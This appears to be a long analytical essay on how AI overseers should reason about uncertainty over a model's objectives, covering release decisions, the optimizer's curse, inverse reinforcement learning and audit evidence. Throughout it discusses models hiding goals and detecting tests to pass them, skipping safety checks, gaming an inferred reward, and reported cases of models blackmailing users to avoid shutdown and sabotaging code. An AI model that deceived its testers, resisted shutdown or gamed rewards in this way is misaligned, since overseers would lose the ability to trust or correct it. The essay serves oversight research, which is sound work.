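A small change in a probability can reverse a decision, but this is often harmless because the two actions are worth almost the same near the tipping point. In the running case, the overseer should switch from broad to restricted release when the probability of a hidden goal passes 0.32%, so moving from 0.30% to 0.35% reverses the decision. If the right probability is 0.35% and the overseer releases the model broadly, the expected loss is 3.3 units on a decision worth about 55.

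The error is also expensive when the consequences jump at a limit. Suppose a hospital must pay 200 units in fines and repairs if its agent breaches its permissions more than ten times per thousand tasks, and a filter costing 20 units would keep any agent under that limit. The mean rate is 5.7, so a hospital that acts on the mean expects to pay nothing and goes without the filter. But there is a 25% chance that the true rate is twenty, so the expected penalty is 50 units, and going without the filter costs 30 units more on average than buying it.

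With a limit of five, the hospital overvalues the filter instead. The mean is now above the limit, so the hospital treats the penalty of 200 as certain and would pay 150 for the filter. The chance of exceeding the limit is still only 25%, so the filter is worth no more than 50.

Rating categories have the same effect on anyone who sees only the rating. Suppose a company rates agents as low risk if their best estimate is under 6 breaches per thousand tasks, medium from 6 to 10, and high above 10. The agent with a mean of 5.7 is rated low. A second agent, known to breach its permissions exactly 7 times per thousand tasks, is rated medium. If the penalty applies above 10 breaches, the low-risk agent has an expected penalty of 50 and the medium-risk agent has none. A board that has one filter to allocate and sees only the ratings would wrongly put it on the medium-risk agent.

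Measurement error leads to more wrong decisions when an agent's true breach rate is near the limit. Suppose an agent passes a thousand-task test if it commits ten or fewer breaches. An agent whose true rate is 12 per thousand will pass about 35% of the time, and one whose true rate is 8 per thousand will fail about 18% of the time. If the developer may take the test three times and submit the best result, the agent with a true rate of 12 will pass 72% of the time.

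Overseers can avoid most of this by asking for the probability of each category instead of the category the best estimate falls in. The hospital should then buy the filter whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. If its uncertainty about the rate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the chance is above 10% when the mean is above 6.2, so the working limit is 6.2 instead of 10. With a penalty of 2,000, the working limit would be about 3. With the original penalty and a standard deviation of 1, it would be 8.7.

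### Steps that nobody can undo

Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the company can't recall the copies. If it hosts the model on its own servers instead, it can still change the model or switch it off.

Economists studied this kind of choice in the 1970s, using dams and forests as examples. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, showed that replacing random payoffs with certain ones biases the choice towards the irreversible action. Treating the payoffs as certain leaves out what the decision-maker could learn by waiting, which they can use only if they have kept the other option open.

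Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being good. Publishing the weights is worth +100 if the model is good and −300 if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60. Hosting is worth +40 or −100 in each of two periods, so its expected value is 26 per period and 52 in total. On these figures the company should publish.

Now suppose the company will learn after the first period whether the model is good. If the model is bad, the company stops hosting it and the payoff in the second period is zero.

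| Plan | Model is good (90%) | Model is bad (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +100 | −300 | 60 |
| Host for both periods | +80 | −200 | 52 |
| Host, then stop if it is bad | +80 | −100 | 62 |

Hosting is now better. The extra 10 units come from Jensen's inequality, because the larger of two numbers is a convex function of them. Without learning, the company chooses whichever of hosting and stopping is better on average, which is worth 26 in the second period. With learning, it chooses the better option in each case, which is worth 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36. The company that compared 60 with 52 used the right probabilities but averaged the payoffs before allowing for the later choice.

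In *What's the Option?*, Traeger (2013) divides the value of waiting into two amounts. The quasi-option value is the gain from learning before the later decision, here 62 − 52 = 10. The simple option value is the gain from being able to act later even if one learns nothing, which is zero here. The decision-maker should take the permanent step now only if it is worth more than never taking it by a margin greater than the sum of these two amounts. Publishing is worth 60 − 52 = 8 more than hosting, which is less than 10, so the company should wait.

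The simple option value and the quasi-option value are both positive if the company can also publish in the second period. Suppose publishing late is worth half as much, +50 or −150. A company that learns nothing would host first and then publish, which gives 26 + 30 = 56, so the simple option value is 4. A company that learns the truth would publish only a good model, which gives 26 + 0.9 × 50 = 71, so the quasi-option value is 15. The total of 19 is well above the lead of 8. But in finance, "option value" usually means the gain over the best now-or-never choice. Traeger's formula puts that gain at 2 in the table and 11 in this version.

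The argument for waiting depends on learning something. If the company finds out the truth during the first period with probability q, hosting is worth 52 + 10q, which exceeds 60 only if q is above 80%. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, makes the general point that delay gains nothing if the uncertainty can't be resolved. In the running case, a few months of supervised use would probably reveal corner-cutting but might not reveal a hidden goal, particularly if the system can tell that it is being supervised. An overseer who worries mainly about hidden goals therefore has to justify hosting more by the smaller harm it allows than by what it will reveal.

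Waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of global warming, where acting early spends money that nobody can recover and acting late commits the planet to more warming. Similarly, if a laboratory holds back a model that would have found a treatment, nobody can get back the benefits lost during the delay.

Sometimes an irreversible step is the only way to get information. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the preference for flexibility can disappear in such cases, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Similarly, a company that only hosts a model never sees what strangers would do if they could retrain it. It might reasonably publish the weights of a small model, which it could not undo, to find out what would happen if it published those of a large one.

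Economists have also disputed whether the result holds when the choice is a matter of degree. For example, a firm might buy machines before it knows what price its product will sell for, and hire workers afterwards. Expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy more machines or fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace them. Larry Epstein argued from models like this that the effect often fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the conditions in the literature are sufficient but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are special cases, probably of little practical importance. The dispute doesn't affect all-or-nothing steps such as publishing weights, but it could matter for how many customers a company admits at once.

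People seem to understand the basic idea. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports strong support for Henry's result, with subjects taking less irreversible positions when they expected more information.

The effect may still be small compared with the rest of the calculation. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the benefits to other countries. In the hosting example, hosting is better without learning if the harm from publishing a bad model exceeds 380 units, and with learning if it exceeds 280. The quasi-option value therefore changes the decision only if the harm is between 280 and 380 units. An overseer who thinks the harm could be in the thousands should host the model either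 way.

To correct the error, the overseer compares whole plans instead of first moves. For each possible objective, they write down what they would do later if they learned it was the true one, and only then average the results across objectives.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Suppose a laboratory trains ten versions of a model, gives each a safety test and releases the one with the highest score. That score will probably overstate how safe the version is, even if the test is unbiased. Picking the highest score favors lucky results as well as safer versions, and the laboratory can't tell how much of the score is due to luck.

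Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even if every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short. Write V for a candidate's score and μ for its true value, let i be the candidate with the highest score and let j be the one that is truly best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.

The first step holds because j is truly the best, and the second because i has the highest score. The right-hand side is the error in the score of one fixed candidate, which averages zero, so the average error in the winner's score is at least zero.

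*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good candidates whose scores have independent, normally distributed errors. On average, the winner's score is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two candidates, 0.85 with three, 1.54 with ten and about 2 with thirty. If ten versions of a model all deserve 70 points and the test's error has a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner will score about 76 on average.

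The winner's score is overstated most when the candidates are equally good. If one is clearly better, it usually wins, and its score is as likely to be too low as too high. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) shows that as the candidates move apart, the overstatement shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. With three candidates spaced one standard deviation apart, the best one wins 73% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 first published. With a spacing of two standard deviations, the best one wins 92% of the time and the average overstatement is 0.21.

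The effect is also smaller when candidates share errors. In an example from Ben-Haim's notes, two candidates of equal quality have scores that are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the winner's score has a 75% chance of being too high. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the average error is zero. Versions of one model that take the same test will share many errors. Those errors could make all their scores far too high, but the selection won't have made the errors worse.

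The laboratory may still have made the best choice available. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the problem is the overestimate of that choice's value. The overestimate causes a bad decision when the laboratory compares the winner with something outside the group it was chosen from. Suppose the rule is to release nothing that scores below 75. A single version whose true score is 70 would pass by luck about 11% of the time. If the laboratory tests ten such versions and submits the one with the highest score, it passes 67% of the time.

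The blog post's example is a decision tree, in which the analyst picks the better-looking option at every branch and then averages over the branches. If the payoffs are estimates, the value of the whole tree comes out too high. The 62 units in the hosting example also depend on a choice between continuing and stopping in the second period, so the company would overvalue the plan to wait if it treated noisy evidence about the model as the truth.

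The gain from waiting and the optimizer's curse both arise because the maximum is a convex function. A company that learns the truth before it chooses gets all of the higher average, while a laboratory that chooses by noisy scores gets only part of it. The size of that part depends on how much the candidates' true quality varies. If it varies as much as the noise, half of the winner's lead over the average score is real.

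Smith and Winkler's correction is to combine each score with a prior, meaning a distribution over how good such candidates usually are, before comparing them. With normal distributions, a prior mean m, a spread τ in true quality and a standard deviation σ in the test, the adjusted estimate for a score V is

m + (V − m) × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

In the example with a prior mean of 70 and σ = 4, a winning score of 76.2 shrinks to 73.1 if true quality has a standard deviation of 4 points, and to 71.2 if it has a standard deviation of 2. If the candidates are identical, the score shrinks to 70.

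If every candidate took the same test, this adjustment leaves the order unchanged. If some scores are more precise than others, it can change the order. Suppose version A scores 80 on a short test with σ = 8, and version B scores 77 on a long one with σ = 2. With the prior mean of 70 and τ = 4, A's estimate falls to 72 and B's to 75.6, so the laboratory should choose B. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the problem, gives a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Nine others contain 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest label is 60.

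This remedy needs a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where it should come from. For ordinary quality scores, a laboratory can estimate one by comparing earlier models' scores with their later performance. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a method of this type in simulations and on real data at Meta. It reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. A simpler remedy is to give the winning model a fresh test and use only the new score. That score has no selection error, provided that the laboratory doesn't respond to it by picking another winner.

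Neither remedy works if a version can detect the test and hide its goal. Suppose each of ten versions has an independent 1% chance of hiding a goal, and any version that does always gets the top score because it detects the test. The chance that the winner hides a goal is 9.6%, almost ten times the chance for a version picked at random. With the running case's payoffs, and corner-cutting still at 9%, the value of restricted release drops from 50.8 to about 3, and an eleventh version would make withholding the better choice. A fresh test won't help, because the same version will detect that one too. Training can also select for hidden goals, on a much larger scale, if several objectives would earn the reward equally well.

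This is an extreme case. Versions that come from the same earlier model may share an objective, and then the chance stays near 1% no matter how many the laboratory compares. But the laboratory can easily reduce the risk by choosing a version on usefulness alone and running safety tests only on that one. The chosen version is then no more likely than any other to pass the safety tests by deception, unless deceptive versions also tend to be more useful.

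## Building a distribution over the system's possible objectives

Every calculation so far has started from three objectives with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. A real overseer has to come up with both the objectives and their probabilities. The list of objectives comes first, because Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of an objective left off it.

### Types, weights and a grid

A short list of named types, like the one in the running case, is the easiest to use in a decision because the overseer can assign a payoff to each type. Researchers also use lists to recognise goals automatically. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) takes a set of candidate goals and trains one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each, using recordings of agents pursuing that goal. It then scores a new agent's behaviour under every policy. The recordings can include clumsy or biased behaviour,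 so the method can recognise a goal that an agent pursues badly. An overseer could build a similar set by training some models to cut corners.

A list of types hides differences of degree. A model that skips one check in a thousand and a model that skips half of them both cut corners, and the payoff of −50 for broad release is at best an average over the two. To capture degrees, researchers usually write the objective as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number that is higher the more the system favours it:

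R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Each φ measures a feature of the outcome, and each θ is the weight the system puts on it. A system with a weight of 10 on finishing a task and 1 on each completed check would skip nine checks to finish one task. The distribution over objectives is now a distribution over the weights, so it can't include a goal that no feature measures. The overseer also still has to work out what a system with given weights would do before writing down any payoffs.

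The choice of features also affects how much a person can understand. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses activations, the numbers inside a network as it runs, as features. It fits one set of weights to the activations before the model reasons in writing and another to those after. Activations are plentiful, but no one can read an objective directly from them. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model search for a short program that computes the reward, which a person can inspect line by line. They tested this on tasks including simulated robots and phone use. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the observations into groups and look for a simple reward function for each, which would suit a system that behaves as if it had different aims in different settings.

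*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, describes a grid that sorts faults by whether there is reason to expect them and by whether they appear across a wide range of inputs or only for specific ones. Anthropic then estimates the harm from each part of the grid. It calls the wide-ranging faults "pervasive" and expects them to show up in training or testing. It calls the others "context-dependent", and tests could plausibly miss them. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a single computation in a given context, so the grid doesn't require the system to have one objective and can cover scattered failures that a list of types leaves out.

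In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, Zvi Mowshowitz likes the definitions but objects to treating context-dependent faults as milder. He notes that the context could be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it has a lot to gain. Researchers have produced such faults. Qureshi's summary of work by Owain Evans describes a model that could pass standard safety tests while keeping a fault tied to mentions of the sea.

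The grid is most useful as an addition to a list of types. The overseer in the running case could split the 9% for corner-cutting into, say, 6% for a model that cuts corners everywhere and 3% for one that does so only near a deadline. The payoffs might be the same for both, but if ordinary tests found no corner-cutting, that would be strong evidence against the first and almost none against the second.

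### The catch-all

No list of possible objectives is complete, so overseers should reserve some probability for "none of the above". Like every other entry, this catch-all needs a payoff and a probability, and both are hard to set for an objective nobody has described.

The overseer often doesn't need an exact payoff for the catch-all. Suppose the catch-all gets a probability of 5%, taken from the intended objective. The rest of the list then contributes 0.85 × 60 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × (−500) = 47.8 to the value of restricted release. Withholding the model is better only if the unlisted objective would do more than 47.8 ÷ 0.05 = 956 units of harm under restriction, about twice as much as a hidden goal would. Even without knowing what the objective is, the overseer can judge whether supervisors would let that much harm happen.

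An overseer could estimate the probability from past surprises. If two of its last forty models turned out to have a serious fault that nobody had listed, 5% is a reasonable starting estimate.

A catch-all hypothesis also keeps the overseer from settling for the least bad explanation on the list when a result is strange. Suppose testers catch the model doing something that a well-behaved system would do once in 100,000 tests, a corner-cutter once in 1,000 and a system with a hidden goal once in 10,000. With only these three hypotheses, the overseer becomes 90% sure that the model cuts corners, even though a corner-cutter would rarely behave this way. Adding a catch-all with a prior probability of 5%, under which such behaviour has a 1% chance, lowers the probability of corner-cutting to 15% and raises that of the catch-all to 83%. The 1% is a guess, but any guess well above 0.1% would give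 the overseer reason to stop and rethink the list.

Anthropic's August report similarly names eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe, adds a term for any others, and judges that term to be low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried its best to think of everything. Mowshowitz adds that dealing with eight known dangers is weak evidence about unknown ones, unless someone held those eight out as a fair test. Both objections are sound and justify giving the catch-all a larger share of the probability.

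### Where the starting probabilities come from

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its prior expectations on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard researchers found it to deliberately produce subtly misaligned models.

Experience with earlier models is the easiest of these to turn into a number. Suppose the overseer starts with a 1% probability of a hidden goal and gives it as much weight as a record of 100 models, one of which hid a goal. After n more models without a hidden goal, the probability is 1 ÷ (100 + n), so 20 such models lower it to 0.83%. Getting it below the tipping point of 0.32% would take more than 200.

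Even this estimate assumes that the overseer would have noticed a hidden goal. If the checks on those twenty models would have caught only half of any hidden goals, the probability falls only to 0.91%. Anthropic's August argument relies on the same assumption, and also on its newest models resembling earlier, weaker ones because the training was similar. Mowshowitz doubts that the company would notice. Anthropic had run 141,006 tests in which its models had unintended internet access, and discovered this only in a later review.

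The record on milder faults is much worse. In 2025 researchers reported that models from several companies would blackmail a user in experimental scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds cases of leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling. Experiments can show that a failure is possible without showing how common it is, but given this record an overseer might well put more than 9% on corner-cutting and similar faults. In the running case, restricted release would still be the best choice, worth 42.4, if corner-cutting had a probability of 30% and the hidden goal stayed at 1%.

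To use training incentives, the overseer asks which objectives would have earned the reward. In the case of ChatGPT's flattery, an honest system would have scored well, but one that aimed to please would have scored at least as well. That is a reason to raise the probability of flattery before running any test. The training data matter too. Qureshi describes an experiment in which researchers taught a model to prefer owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same original model. If a model learned from another model's output, its overseer should therefore ask what faults the other model had, even if the data look harmless.

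Anthropic's argument from difficulty is that models deliberately trained to be broadly misaligned misbehaved in obvious ways, so a naturally misaligned model probably would too. This is the weakest of the three arguments. The obvious misbehavior may reflect how researchers made those models, and Anthropic itself became less confident after an incident in which OpenAI's systems hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

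An overseer who can't defend one set of starting probabilities can carry several through the calculation.

### People expect AI systems to choose as they would

An economic experiment suggests that intuition is a poor source for these numbers. For *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States in January 2025. Each participant first made nine decisions for small amounts of real money, such as how much to bet and how much to give to a stranger. They then saw the instructions that an AI chatbot had received to decide on behalf of a busy user, and predicted its average choice in the same nine problems and one new one. A prediction within 10% of the right answer earned a bonus. The chatbot, GPT-4o, answered without reasoning first.

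| Average | People's own choice | People's prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the group's average guess | 51 | 49 | 24 |

He and colleagues score the average prediction from 0, if it matches what people chose themselves, to 1, if it matches what the AI chose. The scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

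Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more than other participants predicted, although its actual choice was the same for everyone. Across the problems, this slope ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Generous participants also predicted a more generous AI in the new problem, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. A second group of 300 projected their tastes onto other people about as strongly, but predicted those people's choices more accurately. He and colleagues found no evidence that people who used AI more often made better predictions.

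They also work out how the error affects someone deciding whether to let an AI act for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that acting on a default gives a person an average loss of 100 units, that they have no time to study the problem, and that they expect the AI to be only 15% as far from their wishes as it really is. If the AI acts, the loss is the square of its distance from their wishes. When the AI is 70 units off, they expect a loss of (0.15 × 70)², or about 110, and use the default. If its maker improves it to 60 units off, they expect a loss of 81, hand over the decision, and lose 3,600, so the improvement in alignment leaves them much worse off.

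The participants were members of the public rather than overseers, and the problems were about taste rather than hidden goals. GPT-4o is also an old model, and He and colleagues accept that newer ones may come closer to what people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto the AI will last longer, because people with different tastes are all predicting the same AI. An overseer who sets the starting probabilities by asking "what would I do in its place?" will probably give the intended objective too high a probability, and should start from the record of earlier models instead.

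### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the actions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for doing this and found that more than one reward function fits any given behaviour. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every way of behaving equally good.

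Early methods picked one reward function from this set. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a distribution over all of them. In their example, an agent moves among a few places and keeps returning to three. Judging by its movements, it might be seeking any one of the three.

Their method begins with a prior over reward functions. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows nothing, and a bell curve centred on zero suits a world in which most things don't matter to the agent. The observer then needs a likelihood, the probability of each action under each reward function. Write Q(s, a, R) for the total reward that the agent can expect in situation s if it takes action a and afterwards does as well as possible by R. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the probability of choosing a is proportional to

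e^(α × Q(s, a, R)).

The agent usually picks actions that serve its objective but sometimes makes mistakes. The number α expresses the observer's confidence in the agent's competence. At zero the agent acts at random, and at very high values it almost never makes a mistake. If the agent doesn't change over time, the observer multiplies the probabilities of all its actions under each possible objective, then applies Bayes' rule.

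Suppose the model in the running case repeatedly chooses whether to run a safety check. If it does what is intended, running the check is worth 2 more to it than skipping, so with α = 1 it has an 88% chance of running the check. If it cuts corners, skipping is worth 1 more, and the chance falls to 27%. If it hides a goal, it acts like a well-behaved system while people are watching, so the chance is again 88%. After five checks in a row, the probabilities of the three objectives are as follows.

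| | Does what is intended | Cuts corners | Hides a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After five checks | 98.9% | 0.03% | 1.1% |

The checks nearly rule out corner-cutting, but they make the hidden goal slightly more probable. The hidden goal stays exactly one-ninetieth as likely as the intended objective, however many checks the overseer watches. Broad release is still worth −11.

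The result for corner-cutting depends heavily on α. The five checks are 377 times more probable from a well-behaved system than from a corner-cutter at α = 1, but only about twice as probable at α = 0.1. The overseer has to choose α or estimate it from other behaviour.

For problems with many situations, nobody can calculate the distribution exactly. Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a random walk among reward functions, which tends towards the more probable ones. Their method recovered the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm in tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, where the observed agents acted reasonably but not perfectly.

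They also prove that an apprentice trying to do well on the expert's unknown objective needs only the mean reward function, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. This is certainty equivalence again, and it doesn't carry over to an overseer. The apprentice is scored by the reward function it is trying to infer, but the overseer's payoffs depend on what the system does to other people. A mixture of 99% good objectives and 1% dangerous ones has a mean that looks much like a good objective, so an overseer who kept only the mean would lose the 1% that determines the decision in the running case.

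Later methods are faster and handle larger problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits an approximate distribution instead of sampling, and it can choose the apprentice's policy based on performance in bad cases as well as on average.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues apply these ideas to language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They train a copy of a model to avoid toxic language, then try to recover the training objective from the outputs alone. A separate program that detects toxic text supplied the training reward, so they can check their method against a known answer.

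For each of many prompts, they collect one continuation from the trained model and one from the original. They describe each text by a list of features φ taken from the model's own internal representation, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The prior on every weight is a bell curve centred on zero. For the likelihood they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, in which the probability that the trained model's text o⁺ beats the original's text o⁻ is

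1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the difference grows. The exact posterior has no simple form, so Bou and colleagues use a mean-field approximation, looking for the closest distribution in which each weight has its own independent bell curve. They split the data into five rounds and use the result of each round as the prior for the next.

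They also separate two reasons for being unsure which text is better. Suppose the overseer has two equally probable sets of weights. If both give a text a 50% chance of winning, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more data about the objective won't reduce it. If one set gives 100% and the other 0%, the overall chance is also 50%, but the uncertainty is epistemic, and learning the right weights would remove it. High epistemic uncertainty marks a prompt on which the inferred objective is untrustworthy.

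The models were small, ranging from 70 million parameters to 8 billion (Llama-3.1-8B), and the prompts came from a public collection of 99,000 made for testing toxicity. The inferred reward scored the trained model's text higher about 75% of the time with Llama-3.2-1B, and 77% with the 8-billion-parameter model. On a separate helpfulness task, the figure was about 73% for both models.

| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | One round | Five rounds |
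|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Skill at spotting single toxic texts (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Epistemic uncertainty about single texts | 0.127 | 0.068 |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −196 | −897 |

The log-determinant measures the volume of the posterior, and a lower value means that fewer sets of weights remain plausible. Bou and colleagues take the fall from −196 to −897, with almost no change in accuracy, as evidence that the five rounds reduced non-identifiability. But Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so if each has a weight, the typical variance of a weight fell by only about 29%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data are used in five portions or all at once, so the difference came either from using more data or from the approximation. Bou and colleagues don't state whether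 the single round used all the data.

The strongest evidence for keeping the whole distribution comes from a test in which Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts and compared how well different measures picked out the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the variance of the inferred reward, which an auditor can calculate only by keeping a distribution, scored 0.86 to 0.88. The average inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity detector scored 0.55 to 0.58.

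Across texts in general, that variance had a correlation of 0.989 with distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from the weighted-sum assumption, under which the variance automatically grows as a text's features move away from the average. The variance is still useful for flagging unfamiliar text, but it wouldn't flag a familiar-looking prompt that triggers a hidden fault.

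Bou and colleagues also trained the original model again using the average inferred reward. With the average from the first round, the model learned to game the reward by producing nonsensical fragments such as "Edit. And" that contained no toxic words. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, because training favours the outputs with the highest estimated reward. With averages from the second round on, the model wrote fluently and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the real reward. The average was a usable best estimate only once the distribution had narrowed.

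An overseer can't yet rely on this method for a release decision. Bou and colleagues knew the objective, which came from a single detector, and nobody was trying to conceal it. The continuations were about 20 tokens long, a sentence or less, whereas the worrying behaviour of current agents happens over long tasks. The method also compares a trained model with its original, so it can show only what training changed.

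The mean-field approximation can also understate uncertainty. Suppose that polite wording and honest content always appear together in the test outputs, so the data determine the sum of their weights but not which of the two the system cares about. Give each weight a prior variance of 1, and let the sum be known with a variance of about 0.01. In the exact posterior, each weight still has a variance of about 0.5, because one can be high if the other is low. The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent and gives each a variance of about 0.01. Bou and colleagues compute the log-determinant from variances of this kind. It is hard to know how much this distorts their result, but an auditor should check a few pairs of related features before trusting a small volume.

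### What behaviour can't reveal

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that some of this ambiguity can be removed. An observer who can place the agent in any environment built from a fixed set of situations and actions can recover the reward function as far as theory allows, with only a small number of experiments. The remaining ambiguity is harmless, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change what the agent prefers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that even this ambiguity disappears if the observer knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation. An overseer could perhaps assume that doing nothing is worth zero to a system, but would have trouble proving it.

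These results depend on the agent being good at pursuing its objective and behaving the same way whoever is watching. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the results no longer apply when a system can recognise a test and the overseer sees only a limited amount of behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of competence and show that no amount of observation is then enough to identify an agent's preferences. They describe an agent by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour could therefore come from an agent that is indifferent to everything and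 acts from habit, one that wants exactly what it does, or one that hates everything it does and plans so badly that it always picks what it hates most.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the last story, absurd as it is. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, the absurd pairs are among the simplest, because someone who knows the behaviour can construct them in a line or two. And for any sensible pair there is another, almost as simple, with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses it. To choose between them, the observer needs assumptions about what agents want or how they err, and can't get these from observation. People share many such assumptions about each other, but whether the same assumptions suit an AI system is an open question.

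Overseers need to consider why a system misbehaves because they see only a sample of its behaviour and have to extrapolate, and different explanations lead to different predictions. If a model skips checks because it plans badly, a more capable version should skip fewer, but if it skips them because it doesn't value them, a more capable version may skip more and hide it better. Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5 places part of the fault in the planner, but an objective that gives little weight to harming strangers could also explain the same conduct.

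Overseers have evidence besides behaviour, such as the training record, written reasoning and the network's internal activity. The theorem doesn't cover this evidence, which is the best hope of telling the explanations apart.

### When the distribution is narrow and wrong

AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the usual assumption that behaviour comes from a fixed policy computed from a reward function. *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that the link between what people want and what they do is too complex for any simple model, so the assumed link will be wrong in practice. The same is very likely true of the link between a language model's objectives and its behaviour.

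More data doesn't correct a wrong assumption about what an agent values. Suppose an agent runs a safety check on 99% of ordinary tasks and 20% of tasks with a deadline, and 5% of the test tasks have deadlines. An overseer who assumes that the agent values the check equally everywhere sees it run 95% of the time. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points after 100 tests and about 0.4 after 10,000. The agent then goes to a hospital where half the tasks have deadlines, and it runs the check 60% of the time, which the extra 9,900 tests did not help the overseer predict.

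The posterior narrowed because the overseer had more data, and it would have narrowed just as fast if the assumption had been right. In the simplest case, with a bell-curve prior and bell-curve errors of known size, the width depends only on the number of observations, not their values. So a shrinking posterior isn't evidence that the model behind it is right. A better check is to compare the model's predictions with the records separately for each kind of task. Here the overseer would see 20% where the model predicts 95%, if the deadlines were recorded.

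The overseer can also put a probability on the whole model being wrong. Suppose an analysis gives a 0.01% chance of a hidden goal, but the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the analysis rests on a false assumption, and that the chance of a hidden goal would be 1% if it does. The overall chance is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1%, or about 0.06%. That is six times the analysis's figure but still below the tipping point of 0.32%, so broad release would be justified if corner-cutting stays at 9%. It would not be justified if the overseer thought the analysis more than 31% likely to be wrong, which is not an unreasonable level of doubt about an analysis of how a system behaves while people are watching it.

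## How far a test result should change the probabilities

A test result is evidence about a system's objective only if it is more probable under some objectives than under others. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable. It is the chance of the result under one hypothesis divided by its chance under another, and it turns Bayes' rule into a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

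Odds are the ratio of two probabilities. In the running case, the odds of a hidden goal against the intended objective are 1 to 90.

Suppose the overseer orders an audit, in which auditors either flag the model or clear it. They flag 80% of systems that have a hidden goal, 30% of those that cut corners, and 5% of those that do what is intended.

| | Does what is intended | Cuts corners | Hides a goal |
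|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After a flag | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| After a clean result | 92.9% | 6.8% | 0.22% |

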